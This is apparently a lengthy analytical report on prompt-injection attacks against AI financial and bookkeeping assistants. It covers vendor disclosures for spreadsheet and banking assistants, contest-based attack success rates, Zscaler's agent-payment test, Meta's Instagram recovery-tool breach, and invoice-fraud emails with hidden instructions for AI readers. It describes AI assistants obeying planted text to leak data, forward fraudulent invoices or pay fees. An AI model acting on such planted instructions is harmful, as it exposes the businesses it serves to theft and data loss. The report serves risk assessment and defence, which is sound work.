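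The attack worked even when the user had turned off the setting that lets the extension make edits without asking. Pressing the stop button did not halt a program that had already started. A business could protect itself by blocking the extension in its ChatGPT workspace settings, but it would first have to know about the weakness.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May 2026, received an automatic reply and wrote again on 12 and 18 May. It published its findings on 25 May without hearing anything more, and it gives no repair date. By then the extension had more than 185,000 downloads, less than a month after its launch. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers as well as users, but PromptArmor argued that OpenAI's documentation had left users unable to judge the risk.

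### The vendor's flaw and the customer's settings

These flaws were shared across customers. None of the demonstrations depended on an unusual choice by one customer, and where a repair was confirmed, the vendor or bank made it for everyone. OpenAI's extension is the clearest evidence, because a user who had chosen the cautious setting was still exposed. At the business bank, a repair that took about two and a half hours from the first reply should have protected every customer who used the assistant.

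Still, no one showed the same text working against a second customer. The way the products work strongly suggests that a flaw was present for every customer, but it doesn't show that the attack would have succeeded each time. Local differences could have changed the outcome. A Bunq account holder who never opened the assistant would not have seen the false message, and a firm that kept the older model in Claude for Excel remained easier to attack than one that used the new default.

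The dates from Ramp and the business bank suggest that getting the vendor to respond is the slow part of a repair, though two cases are too few for a general rule. Ramp took 23 days to confirm receipt of the report and then two days to fix the flaw, so it could have shortened its customers' exposure far more by reading its security mailbox sooner than by programming faster.

A quick repair also depends on the vendor understanding whom the flaw affects. If the business bank had kept to its first judgement that only the person typing was at risk, it might reasonably have given the report a low priority.

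### The same design mistake at several vendors

Ramp and Anthropic built separate products, but text planted in imported figures could make either one insert a formula that leaked data. The most likely reason is that both companies added an assistant to a spreadsheet. Spreadsheets could already import outside figures, and some formulas could already contact other computers. The combination became more dangerous once an assistant could read the figures and write the formulas.

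PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* (May 2026) calls the pattern consistent across Anthropic, Ramp, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. This goes further than its evidence, since it lists completed attacks only on Claude for Excel and Ramp. A separate report on OpenAI's extension brings the count to three vendors. The article's comparison of approval steps is more useful. Ramp's assistant inserted formulas without asking for approval. A tool that the article calls GPT for Excel and Sheets asked once per session, and that approval covered later edits. The first version of Claude for Excel asked for approval but left important information out of the request.

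None of the disclosures concerns Intuit's custom automations, which also rely on consent given in advance. But an approval step in any bookkeeping assistant protects a firm only if the approver can see what will change and where any data or money will go.

Similar mistakes also weaken the argument for spreading customers across vendors. Two tools with different code, and even different language models, can fail in the same way if their designers made the same choice about what the assistant could do without asking. An attacker would still have to adapt the exploit to each product, and a repair at one vendor would not protect the other's customers. But a published flaw gives every vendor something specific to check for. Ramp could have learned from the Claude for Excel case, which PromptArmor had documented three months before reporting the flaw in Ramp's product.

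### Ordinary faults around the model

Most of these attacks needed both a weakness in the surrounding software and a language model that followed planted text. Microsoft fixed another example in March 2026, in a part of Excel that works with its Copilot assistant. Zero Day Initiative's *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) describes the flaw as simple cross-site scripting that an attacker could use to make Copilot send data out. TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026) describes it as a combination of cross-site scripting, an old type of flaw, and indirect prompt injection.

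Descriptions of the Microsoft flaw differ on how much the victim had to do. Sophos' *March Patch Tuesday visits 15 product families* relays Microsoft's explanation that the data could leak without a click from the user. A technical record in STAR Labs' *Microsoft Office Excel* (2026) says that the attack required some user action and rates exploitation as unlikely.

| Product | Weakness outside the language model | Repair |
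|---|---|---|
| Bunq's assistant | A false login request could appear as the bank's own message | Confirmed by Blue41, details not published |
| Business bank's assistant | The website ran part of an answer as code | Answers now appear as plain text |
| Ramp's Sheets AI | Formulas that contact outside servers needed no approval | Confirmed by Ramp, details not published |
| Claude for Excel | The approval request did not show the formula | A warning that shows the formula, though not every time |
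| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | An outside program ran despite the user's approval setting | None reported by 25 May 2026 |
| Excel with Copilot | Excel failed to make text harmless when producing a web page | Microsoft's update of March 2026 |

Only the business bank's flaw and Microsoft's are programming faults in the narrow sense. The three spreadsheet assistants that PromptArmor tested had missing or defective permission checks, also a familiar kind of mistake. Bunq's case is the closest to pure prompt injection, because the attack only required the assistant to write a persuasive message, and it is harder to say which ordinary check failed.

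Developers know how to correct most of these faults, although they cannot fully prevent prompt injection. Once the business bank's website displayed every answer as plain text, an outsider might still have influenced an answer's wording but could no longer use it to take over the session, so the bank did not have to make its language model immune to planted instructions. Designers can apply the same idea more widely by limiting what an assistant's output can trigger.

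Language models also made some old faults easier to reach. Banks' payment systems restrict the characters allowed in a transfer reference, which would normally stop anyone from delivering code that way. Positive Security found that the assistant could undo that protection because it interpreted the reference and produced new text. A vendor that adds an assistant to existing software therefore has to retest the old parts, including those that were safe before.

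### Who reports the flaws, and whether criminals use them

All three firms sell protection against the problem they describe. Blue41's article ends with an offer to assess and monitor the reader's assistants. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, and Positive Security sells attack testing and defensive services. The firms have much more reason to publish successful attacks than failed ones, so these five flaws can't show what share of financial assistants have such flaws.

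Their interest gives less reason to doubt the flaws themselves. Ramp and the business bank told the researchers that they had made fixes, and Anthropic changed its approval request. The only account of Bunq's confirmation comes from Blue41. The report on OpenAI's extension has no confirmation from the company, although PromptArmor published images of the stolen test data arriving at its server.

None of these disclosures reports criminal use. When Microsoft patched its Excel flaw, Zero Day Initiative did not list it as one that attackers were exploiting. Criminals may still have used such flaws undetected, especially to leak data, because a business whose figures have been copied still has the originals and may not notice.

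Broader evidence from 2026 suggests that criminals were trying the method but not yet using it well. In April, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in public web pages, drawn from a source that contained 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Many apparent finds were harmless, such as security articles that quoted examples. A small number did try to make an AI send out data, but Google saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used published research at scale, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Because the search covered only public web pages, it could not detect instructions in private invoices or bank transfers. It also left out social media, and the finding is now eight months old.

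A real theft from a cryptocurrency wallet followed in May. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that a message on the social network X tricked the chatbot Grok and Bankrbot, an agent that can move cryptocurrency, into transferring tokens worth $150,000–200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker offered to return 80 percent. A group representing the token's holders said the offer came only after it had obtained the attacker's personal details.

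The Grok theft is a poor model for an attack on a bookkeeping assistant because the agent could release money itself, which none of the researchers' demonstrations achieved. The cause of the theft is more relevant. Bankrbot's developer said that an earlier version had ignored replies from Grok, to prevent one AI from steering another, and that the developers lost this safeguard when they rewrote the software. They have since restored a stricter version. Customers of a hosted tool could not see that an update had removed such a protection.

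The public record also omits flaws that vendors repair quietly. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in AI agents but issued no public warnings. Users of older versions might never learn they were exposed. Outsiders also have trouble testing financial products. Positive Security saw the first sign of a flaw in its bank's assistant within two minutes of using it, but only someone with a business account at that bank could have tested it. The absence of QuickBooks, Sage and Xero from these disclosures is therefore only weak evidence that their assistants lack similar flaws.

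## Whether an attack that worked once works again

An invoice that steers the joinery firm's assistant may do nothing at the dental practice, although both firms use the same tool. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance from a set of likely ones, so a model can follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. A vendor can reduce this randomness, but the two firms' inputs would still differ. The model processes the invoice along with each firm's supplier details, records and staff requests, and differences in any of these, including how the requests are worded, can change the outcome.

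An exploit can also stop working when the vendor releases a new model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a technique that succeeded in more than 95 percent of OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.1 but in under 10 percent on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Better safeguards can have a similar effect without a change of model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an automated attacker, 7.6 percent of attacks succeeded with the old safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. Either change can stop an exploit for every customer at about the same time.

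Copies of an attack are also easier to recognise than the original, because once one customer reports a false invoice, the vendor can search every other customer's documents for the same text or receiving account. A firm that gets the invoice late may therefore be safer than one that gets it early, even if its settings are less secure.

### An average attack and a proven one

A published success rate usually averages over many different attacks, most of them poor. Someone reusing an exploit has already discarded the poor ones, so the average can badly understate the chance that a proven attack works again.

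In an invented example, testers try 1,000 different texts on one assistant. Of these, 990 never work and the other 10 each work 60 percent of the time, so the average success rate is 0.6 percent. But any text that has worked once must be one of the 10, so its chance of working again is 60 percent, a hundred times the average. More generally, let *q* be a text's chance of success and E the average over all the texts. The published rate is E[*q*], while the chance that a text works again after working once is E[*q*²]/E[*q*], which is higher unless every text has the same chance of success.

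*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of both. It reports on a three-week public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 invented scenarios, such as an assistant sorting a user's email. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside text and tried to make the model take a particular harmful action. In nearly all the scenarios, the model's reply also had to give the user no sign of it.

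Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time when the model used software tools, the setting closest to bookkeeping, and 2.5 percent of the time when it wrote code.

Gray Swan then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again. Many failed even on the model and in the scenario where they had first worked, but on the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. For Claude Opus 4.5, that is at least a hundred times the average attack success rate, much as in the invented example, though the comparison is based on only 44 attacks.

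These repeat runs matter more than the headline rates for customers of one bookkeeping tool, because those customers normally share a model. The results are also optimistic for the attacker, because the scenario never changed between runs, whereas a second firm's books would differ from the first's.

### Carrying an attack to other models and tasks

The same 44 attacks worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5, 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25 to 64 percent worked on other, more vulnerable models.

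An exploit found in a tool built on a weak model is therefore unlikely to threaten a tool built on a much stronger one. An exploit that beats the strongest model is more worrying, because it may work on every vendor's tool, even for customers who have spread their work across several vendors. Dziemian and colleagues caution that contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may make attacks look more portable than they are.

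Some attacks also worked across different tasks. One contestant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A joinery firm's bills and a dental practice's bills probably differ less than those tasks did. But the contestants had help that a criminal sending invoices would lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, they knew exactly which action to aim for, and they saw the model's answer straight away. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, not a forecast of how often real attacks succeed.

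*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports much higher success rates from an earlier contest, near 100 percent across diverse models and settings. Rates that high are possible even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, if attackers can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten tries and 63 percent with 100.

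The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest, at least for the strongest models. Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark from that contest because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Gray Swan has kept running new rounds of the later contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on a model from the AI company Reflection.

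### Current rates for one attempt and for many

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document of test results released with the model, reports tests using 1,130 attacks from a newer round of the Gray Swan contest. The attacks were chosen because they had worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. With up to 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0 percent against Opus 5 and 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

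OpenAI published its own figures for GPT-5.6 in August. They put the three versions of the model in the opposite order.

| Model | Anthropic's test: success within 15 attempts | OpenAI's test: average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | No figure |

The columns measure different things, so their numbers aren't comparable, but the models should rank in the same order in both if resistance is a fixed property of a model. Different attacks exploit different weaknesses. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from its own automated attacker, and Gray Swan shares contest data with each developer about that developer's models. Either company's models may therefore do better on familiar kinds of attack than on new ones. A bookkeeping vendor that chose a model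 using only one column could end up with the one that ranks worst in the other.

Google's models are harder to compare. In a spring 2026 comparison of safety documents, VentureBeat found no prompt-injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic includes Gemini 3.1 Pro in its card but says the result is not directly comparable, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against that model. The repeat runs by Dziemian and colleagues are a partial substitute. In those runs, 16 percent of the selected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

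These figures will date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but also that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some kinds of malicious instructions. Both companies have released newer models since.

Repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each had the same independent chance, probably because some scenarios are easy to exploit while others resist however often the attacker tries. If every try against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1 percent chance, at least one of 15 tries would succeed about 38 percent of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵), but the measured figure is 20 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, at least one of 100 independent tries at 4.7 percent would succeed more than 99 percent of the time, but the measured figure is 63 percent.

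In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, an automated attacker had 200 tries in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 tries succeeded (0.54 percent). All of them were in a single scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5 percent.

Resistance also depends on the model's task and the safeguards around it. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting, but that a single attempt in a graphical setting worked 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1 percent with them. In a browser test of newer safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 percent of the time when the model had no protection, and never when Anthropic added one filter on incoming text and another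 on the model's actions. But security researchers have previously adapted their attacks to break defences that had perfect scores.

A business usually can't look up its own assistant in these tables, because the bookkeeping vendor chooses the model that reads the invoices and the safeguards around it. Price may influence that choice. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 90 percent less than its predecessor for shorter requests, which would appeal to a vendor with millions of invoices to read. Haiku 5.5 resisted attacks less well than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, but most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen, which a program that only reads invoices doesn't need to do.

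None of these tests involved a real bookkeeping product. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of security research on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real financial conditions. Gray Swan's newest contest should come somewhat closer to real conditions, since it offers prizes for attacks on AI agents as companies deploy them.

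### Zscaler's payment test

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler tested whether planted text could get an AI agent to send money, starting from live malicious websites. One site posed as documentation for programming software and contained instructions for any AI agent reading the page to pay a $3 licence fee, by card or in cryptocurrency. Paganini (2026) reported the findings on 6 July in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*.

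Zscaler built its own agent with tools for browsing and paying, and ran it with 26 language models. Four of them made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and worked in a closed test environment with no real money. Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, so some of the results may be due to chance.

The websites were real, but Zscaler did not show that any AI agent outside its laboratory had paid. The cryptocurrency address on the site had received money, though in larger amounts than the fee, and Zscaler suggests that the criminals may have used the address in earlier scams. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so people could have paid too. Zscaler still writes of "measurable real-world impact", and OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*,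 an entry with an AI-generated summary, says that the campaigns caused financial losses, a claim that Zscaler's evidence doesn't support.

Four out of 26 models is about 15 percent, but the share of customers affected would depend on which model their vendor used. The page might have worked on many of a vendor's customers if the vendor had built its tool on one of those four models, and on almost none if it had used one of the other 22.

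In its second experiment, Zscaler used a site that imitated a cryptocurrency service and asked the models which web addresses they could trust. When the models could also see the genuine site, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without it, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. A bookkeeping assistant that sees a supplier's stored record next to the invoice can make a similar comparison, but it has nothing to compare the invoice with if the firm has never paid that supplier before.

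### Four conditions that must all hold

A false invoice takes money from a customer only if the assistant reads the text, obeys it and can act without a person's approval, and the bank then lets the payment through. The chance that all four happen is the product of their probabilities, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions having been met.

The values below are invented.

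| Condition | Invented value | What mostly decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the text | 60% | Partly the shared invoice reader, partly whether the customer has switched it on |
| The assistant obeys it | 15% | The model, instructions and safeguards that all customers share |
| The assistant may act without approval | 10% | The customer's permissions, often left at the vendor's default |
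| The bank does not stop the payment | 30% | The customer's bank and its payee check |

Multiplying them gives 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0027, or 0.27 percent. If the attacker sent the invoice to 100,000 customers, about 270 would lose money.

The second value, the invented 15 percent, is very uncertain given the published measurements. If the attack worked 0.2 percent of the time, the rate Anthropic measured for a single attempt on Opus 5, about four customers would lose money. If it worked 50 percent of the time, the lowest rate at which proven attacks worked again on the Claude and GPT models in the Gray Swan contest, 900 would. So 15 percent is high for an untested text but could be low for one that has already worked on the same tool. The third value may be too high for products now on sale, because none of the Intuit and Sage documents describes an assistant that can pay a supplier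 without approval.

Some firms also face a much greater risk than the 0.27 percent average. In this example, 10 percent of customers let the assistant act alone, and the bank would fail to stop the payment for 30 percent of those, so 3,000 of the 100,000 firms have neither protection. Each of the 3,000 has a 60 percent chance that its assistant reads the text and a 15 percent chance that the assistant then obeys, which makes its risk 9 percent. All 270 expected losses fall on these firms. A vendor that reported only the average would understate their risk by a factor of more than 30.

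The estimate of 270 victims also assumes that the local weaknesses are unrelated. If banks failed to stop 60 percent of the payments from firms without an approval step, the expected number of victims would double to 540, even if the average failure rate across all customers' banks stayed at 30 percent.

All the customers use the same tool, so they share its tendency to obey the attack text, and the number of victims could also be far from the average. If the 15 percent applied to each firm independently, the number would almost always be close to 270. If the text instead had a 15 percent chance of working on this tool at all, there would be 1,800 victims 15 percent of the time and none otherwise. The truth is probably in between, because good attacks in the contest worked again more often than the average suggests but still failed on many repeat runs.

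The example also shows where a defence does the most good. If the model obeyed the invoice half as often, the expected number of victims would fall from 270 to 135, and every exposed firm would benefit at once. If the vendor instead required a person's approval by default, and only 1 percent of customers then let the assistant act alone, the number would fall to 27. Any one of the 3,000 firms could require approval without waiting for either change, which would cut its own risk from 9 percent to nearly zero, provided that the person actually checks the payment. If the vendor recognised the invoice and used a central halt after a fifth of the copies had arrived, about 54 customers would lose money instead of 270.

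Stealing information takes fewer steps. A leak like the one in Ramp's Sheets AI involves no payment, so the bank cannot stop it. Where an assistant can also send data out without asking, the attack needs to meet only the first two conditions. With the same invented values, 60 percent of 15 percent is 9 percent, so the attacker would get data from 9,000 of the 100,000 customers.

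## Cases in which one method was used against many targets

In spring 2026, outsiders used a single weakness in an Instagram AI tool against thousands of people. The tool was unrelated to bookkeeping, but the official filings include dates and victim numbers, which none of the disclosures about financial assistants do. Fraudsters have also been sending very large numbers of near-identical false invoices to accounts departments, and one campaign in October included instructions meant for AI assistants.

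### Six weeks of password resets

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, let its AI support assistant reset passwords and fix other account problems without a human agent. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* describes the assistant as a replacement for support staff in routine cases. A user who could not log in could ask it to email a link for choosing a new password.

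The system should have sent that link only to an email address already on the account. It didn't properly check the address in the request against the one on the account, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. A stranger could therefore receive the link for someone else's account.

According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April and was discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. The notices list 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. Meta's letter gives 37 for Nebraska as an upper bound. Meta counted users who had no second login factor, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts a stranger had probably entered, but the rightful owners may have made some of those resets themselves. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the total.

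The total averages about 460 accounts a day over the six weeks, but the filings do not show how the takeovers were spread over that period. At an even pace, a halt after one week would have limited the damage to about 3,200 accounts. The same halt would have prevented nearly all of the takeovers if most of them came late.

Complaints from victims might have alerted Meta sooner, but users who had lost their accounts said they had no way to report the problem to a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. A company that replaces its support staff with software can lose this source of early warnings.

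### From a private method to a public one

Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites 404 Media's reporting that people on the messaging service Telegram had been discussing the weakness since March. The first misuse in the Maine filing came later, so either the discussion began before the thefts or Meta's records omit the earliest ones.

The method became more widely known on 31 May, when instructions for it began to spread through several Telegram channels, along with a video from pro-Iranian hackers (Krebs on Security, 2026). Over the same weekend, intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account but disputed that the intruders had used this method.

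Meta discovered the misuse on the day the instructions spread. Meta didn't explain in its letter what alerted it, but the dates suggest that the publicity led to the discovery. If so, people seeking attention spoiled the method for those who wanted to make money from it. The same problem applies to any exploit against a shared tool, because each additional person who uses the exploit makes discovery more likely.

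The accounts were valuable for their names. Collectors pay for short names, common first names and names of countries, and one name can sell for thousands of dollars. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers claimed on Telegram that the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars. That figure is their estimate of resale value, not a total of completed sales. It averages about $25 for each of the 20,225 accounts, but a few desirable names probably made up most of it. The other accounts were worth little to the thieves, but their owners still lost access to them and possibly the privacy of their messages.

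### The second login factor

Engadget reported that hackers could request resets for Instagram accounts that required a second factor, such as a code from the user's phone, but could not take them over. The weakness in the shared system was present for every user, but whether hackers could take over an account depended on a setting that its user controlled.

Meta gave the same explanation, and so did the hackers, who said their method failed whenever a second factor was switched on. The hackers had little reason to understate what they could do. Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

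Some victims disagreed, claiming that the chatbot got round the second factor, CPO Magazine reports. They may have lost their accounts in another way or been wrong about their settings. Meta's total can't settle the question because it includes only accounts without a second factor.

The second factor worked because it did not depend on the password reset, which the thief controlled. The thief could get a new password but still lacked the second factor needed to log in. A second approver or a bank's payee check can protect a business in a similar way.

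### Whether the chatbot failed or the code did

In its letter, Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Journalists gave the chatbot a central role in the hacks. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), published by this week in security, reported that hackers had repeatedly tricked the chatbot simply by asking. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots are as open to persuasion as the human support staff whom fraudsters have always manipulated.

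Both accounts can be true, since the chatbot accepted a stranger's request and the code behind it then carried the request out. The published descriptions are of a plain request, with little sign that the hackers had to persuade the model to break a rule, so "tricked" suggests more resistance than they seem to have met. Meta's wording favours Meta, because the company chose to let a chatbot start password resets and users had no reason to care which component was supposed to check the address.

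Meta's explanation of the cause is more useful, though. A stricter model might have refused some of the requests, but it could not have identified who was typing. Comparing the address with the one on file would have done so in nearly every case, and ordinary code can make that comparison every time and can't be persuaded to skip it. Consistent with this, Meta promised to correct the address check before bringing the tool back.

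The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller first. That may be true, although Goldin's comparison is a reminder that human agents get fooled too. Still, a human agent handles one caller at a time, and a colleague may notice when the same odd request keeps arriving.

### Meta's repair

Meta switched the tool off on the day it identified the misuse and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had produced. Switching off the tool was a central halt, in which a vendor disables a function for all its customers at once. Cancelling the links mattered because a thief who already had one could otherwise have used it after the shutdown.

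Meta then put all potentially affected accounts behind a compulsory security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

On Monday 1 June a Meta spokesperson said the problem was fixed. The next day more users reported losing access, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only just noticed, or Meta's security check may have locked them out. People selling stolen accounts also have a reason to say that their method still works. These possible explanations don't prove that the attacks had completely stopped, and a bookkeeping vendor stopping an attack in progress could expect the same confusion in the first days.

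### What carries over to bookkeeping

The closest equivalent to the unchecked email address is a supplier's stored bank account. In both cases, software stores a detail that determines where something valuable goes, and an outsider wants to replace it.

| | Instagram's recovery tool | AI bookkeeping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How an outsider reaches it | By opening a chat | Through a document or message that the firm's staff or software bring in |
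| What the outsider sees | The reply, at once | Usually nothing |
| Check that the code should make | The email address belongs to the account holder | The bank account belongs to the supplier |
| Protection outside the tool | A second login factor | A payee check at the bank, or a phone call to the supplier |
| What a thief gains | Control of an account, within minutes | Money, once a payment has gone through and the thief has moved it on |

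The differences in the first two rows make bookkeeping assistants harder to attack. Anyone could ask Meta's tool about any account and try again if it refused, whereas someone who sends the joinery firm a false invoice may never learn what its assistant did with it. The difference in the last row also favours the bookkeeping customer, because a bank can question or stop a payment, while the Instagram thief could take the name without any further check after logging in.

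The Instagram case is in one respect more worrying than the attacks on language models in Gray Swan's contest, which worked on some runs and failed on others. The Instagram fault was a missing check, and an outsider who finds a fault of this kind can expect it to work the same way against each customer. A better language model won't help much. A vendor that relies on low published attack success rates for its model could overlook such a fault.

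Meta's tool is more like an accounting vendor's support desk than the part of its product that reads invoices. If a vendor let an AI assistant restore access for customers who had lost their passwords, and the assistant lacked the same check, a stranger could log in with all of a customer's rights. For an administrator's account, those could include approving payments. The Instagram case does not show that any accounting vendor has made this mistake.

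### A million emails in three days

Between 3 and 5 August 2026, Microsoft detected more than a million emails sent to persuade companies to pay false invoices of nearly $50,000. Almost 88 percent of the emails went to people in the United States. The sender posed as the chief executive or another senior manager of the recipient's company and told the accounts payable staff that an invoice had been approved.

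The invoice was for a year's subscription to ServiceNow, a maker of business software. Under it, the fraudsters had added an invented conversation between the executive and ServiceNow's president. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had broken into ServiceNow or the other companies whose names the fraudsters used.

In each message, the fraudsters filled in the names of the company and its executive but largely kept the same story and invoice identifiers. This repetition helps an email provider, which can look for the same features in everyone's mail. But Microsoft saw receiving accounts at several banks across the samples, so closing one account would not have stopped payments to the others.

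Microsoft believes that the fraudsters used AI to build their templates, because the emails' code contained long explanatory comments and neatly labelled sections, as AI-written code often does. It cautioned that these signs don't show how much of the campaign AI produced. Mass-mailing software could insert names into a standard letter long before language models existed, so AI may have saved the fraudsters some work without making the campaign possible. One subject line still misspelt "payment", and the invented conversation was inconsistent about who would send the invoice.

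Microsoft's finding that the combination of several deceptions in one email was also new, reported in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026), is doubtful. IT-Online describes another large campaign, found by the email security company Mimecast, that used AI-generated text, false email threads and invented confirmations from chief executives.

ServiceNow's name has appeared in this kind of fraud before. Sublime Security's *Fake W-9 leaves evidence of multiple financial fraud attacks* examines a fake email thread that opened with a message from a supposed ServiceNow executive. The fraudsters attached a W-9, an American tax form that suppliers give their customers. They had reused the file from earlier frauds, and its revision history still held traces of them. Reusing material saves criminals effort, but it also lets investigators connect frauds that would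 otherwise look unrelated.

Microsoft did not publish how many of the emails reached an inbox or how many companies paid. The emails probably went to far fewer than a million companies, since one firm can receive many copies. The campaign shows how cheaply fraudsters can reach accounts departments, but not how often they succeed.

These emails were meant to deceive people, and Microsoft reported no instructions for AI in them. To a bookkeeping assistant, the invoice would be just false data. Comparing the invoice's bank details with those already on file for ServiceNow might catch the fraud, as might a payee check.

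### Invoice fraud with instructions for an assistant

Sublime Security, which sells email protection, saw a campaign on 22 October 2026 that tried to deceive both human and AI readers. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's post about the campaign under 26 October, and Trent (2026) summarises the findings in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

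The visible part was ordinary invoice fraud. The sender posed as a firm's chief executive or a co-founder and typically wrote to the firm's financial controller. The invoice, for about $88,000, used the name of a North American cybersecurity company and offered a 10 percent discount that would soon expire.

The email also contained hidden text addressed to any AI assistant reading the mailbox. The text was meant to get the assistant to forward the message and the invoice to the firm's accounts payable department. It did not ask for a payment or a change to the books. The fraudsters presumably hoped that staff would trust an invoice from the controller's mailbox more than one from a stranger.

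This limited aim makes the attack easier to carry out, because many firms that would never let an assistant pay a bill might readily let it forward email. It also leaves the fraudsters with most of their work. They still have to convince someone in accounts payable that the invoice is real, and get the payment past the firm's approvals and its bank. An assistant that can read and summarise mail but not send it cannot follow the hidden instructions, whichever model it uses.

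Sublime tried the email on several language models. According to Trent, some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognised the attempt and advised the user to report it. Trent gives no numbers and does not name the models.

None of those three outcomes is the forwarded email that the fraudsters wanted. That is only mildly reassuring, because a model asked for a summary may be unable to send email, and Trent does not report whether the models in these tests could. A summary without the hidden text is also hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the instruction or the software around it may have removed the text first. Removal by the software would protect all of its customers, but a model that ignored the instruction once might follow it on the next run.

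Two weeks earlier, another email security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails aimed at both people and AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Google had seen few advanced attempts in April, but it had searched public web pages, not email. The October finds may therefore reflect a change in what criminals do, or just a different place to look. Either way, planted instructions have now turned up in real invoice fraud, which the researchers' staged attacks on financial assistants could not show.

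### No known mass theft through a bookkeeping assistant

The security firms and journalists who reported these findings described no theft of money through an AI bookkeeping assistant, either from one customer or from many customers of the same tool. In the nearest cases, the M.E.Doc attackers reached thousands of firms through an accounting program but destroyed data instead of stealing money, the Instagram thieves took account names, and Zscaler's malicious websites got AI agents to make payments only in a laboratory.

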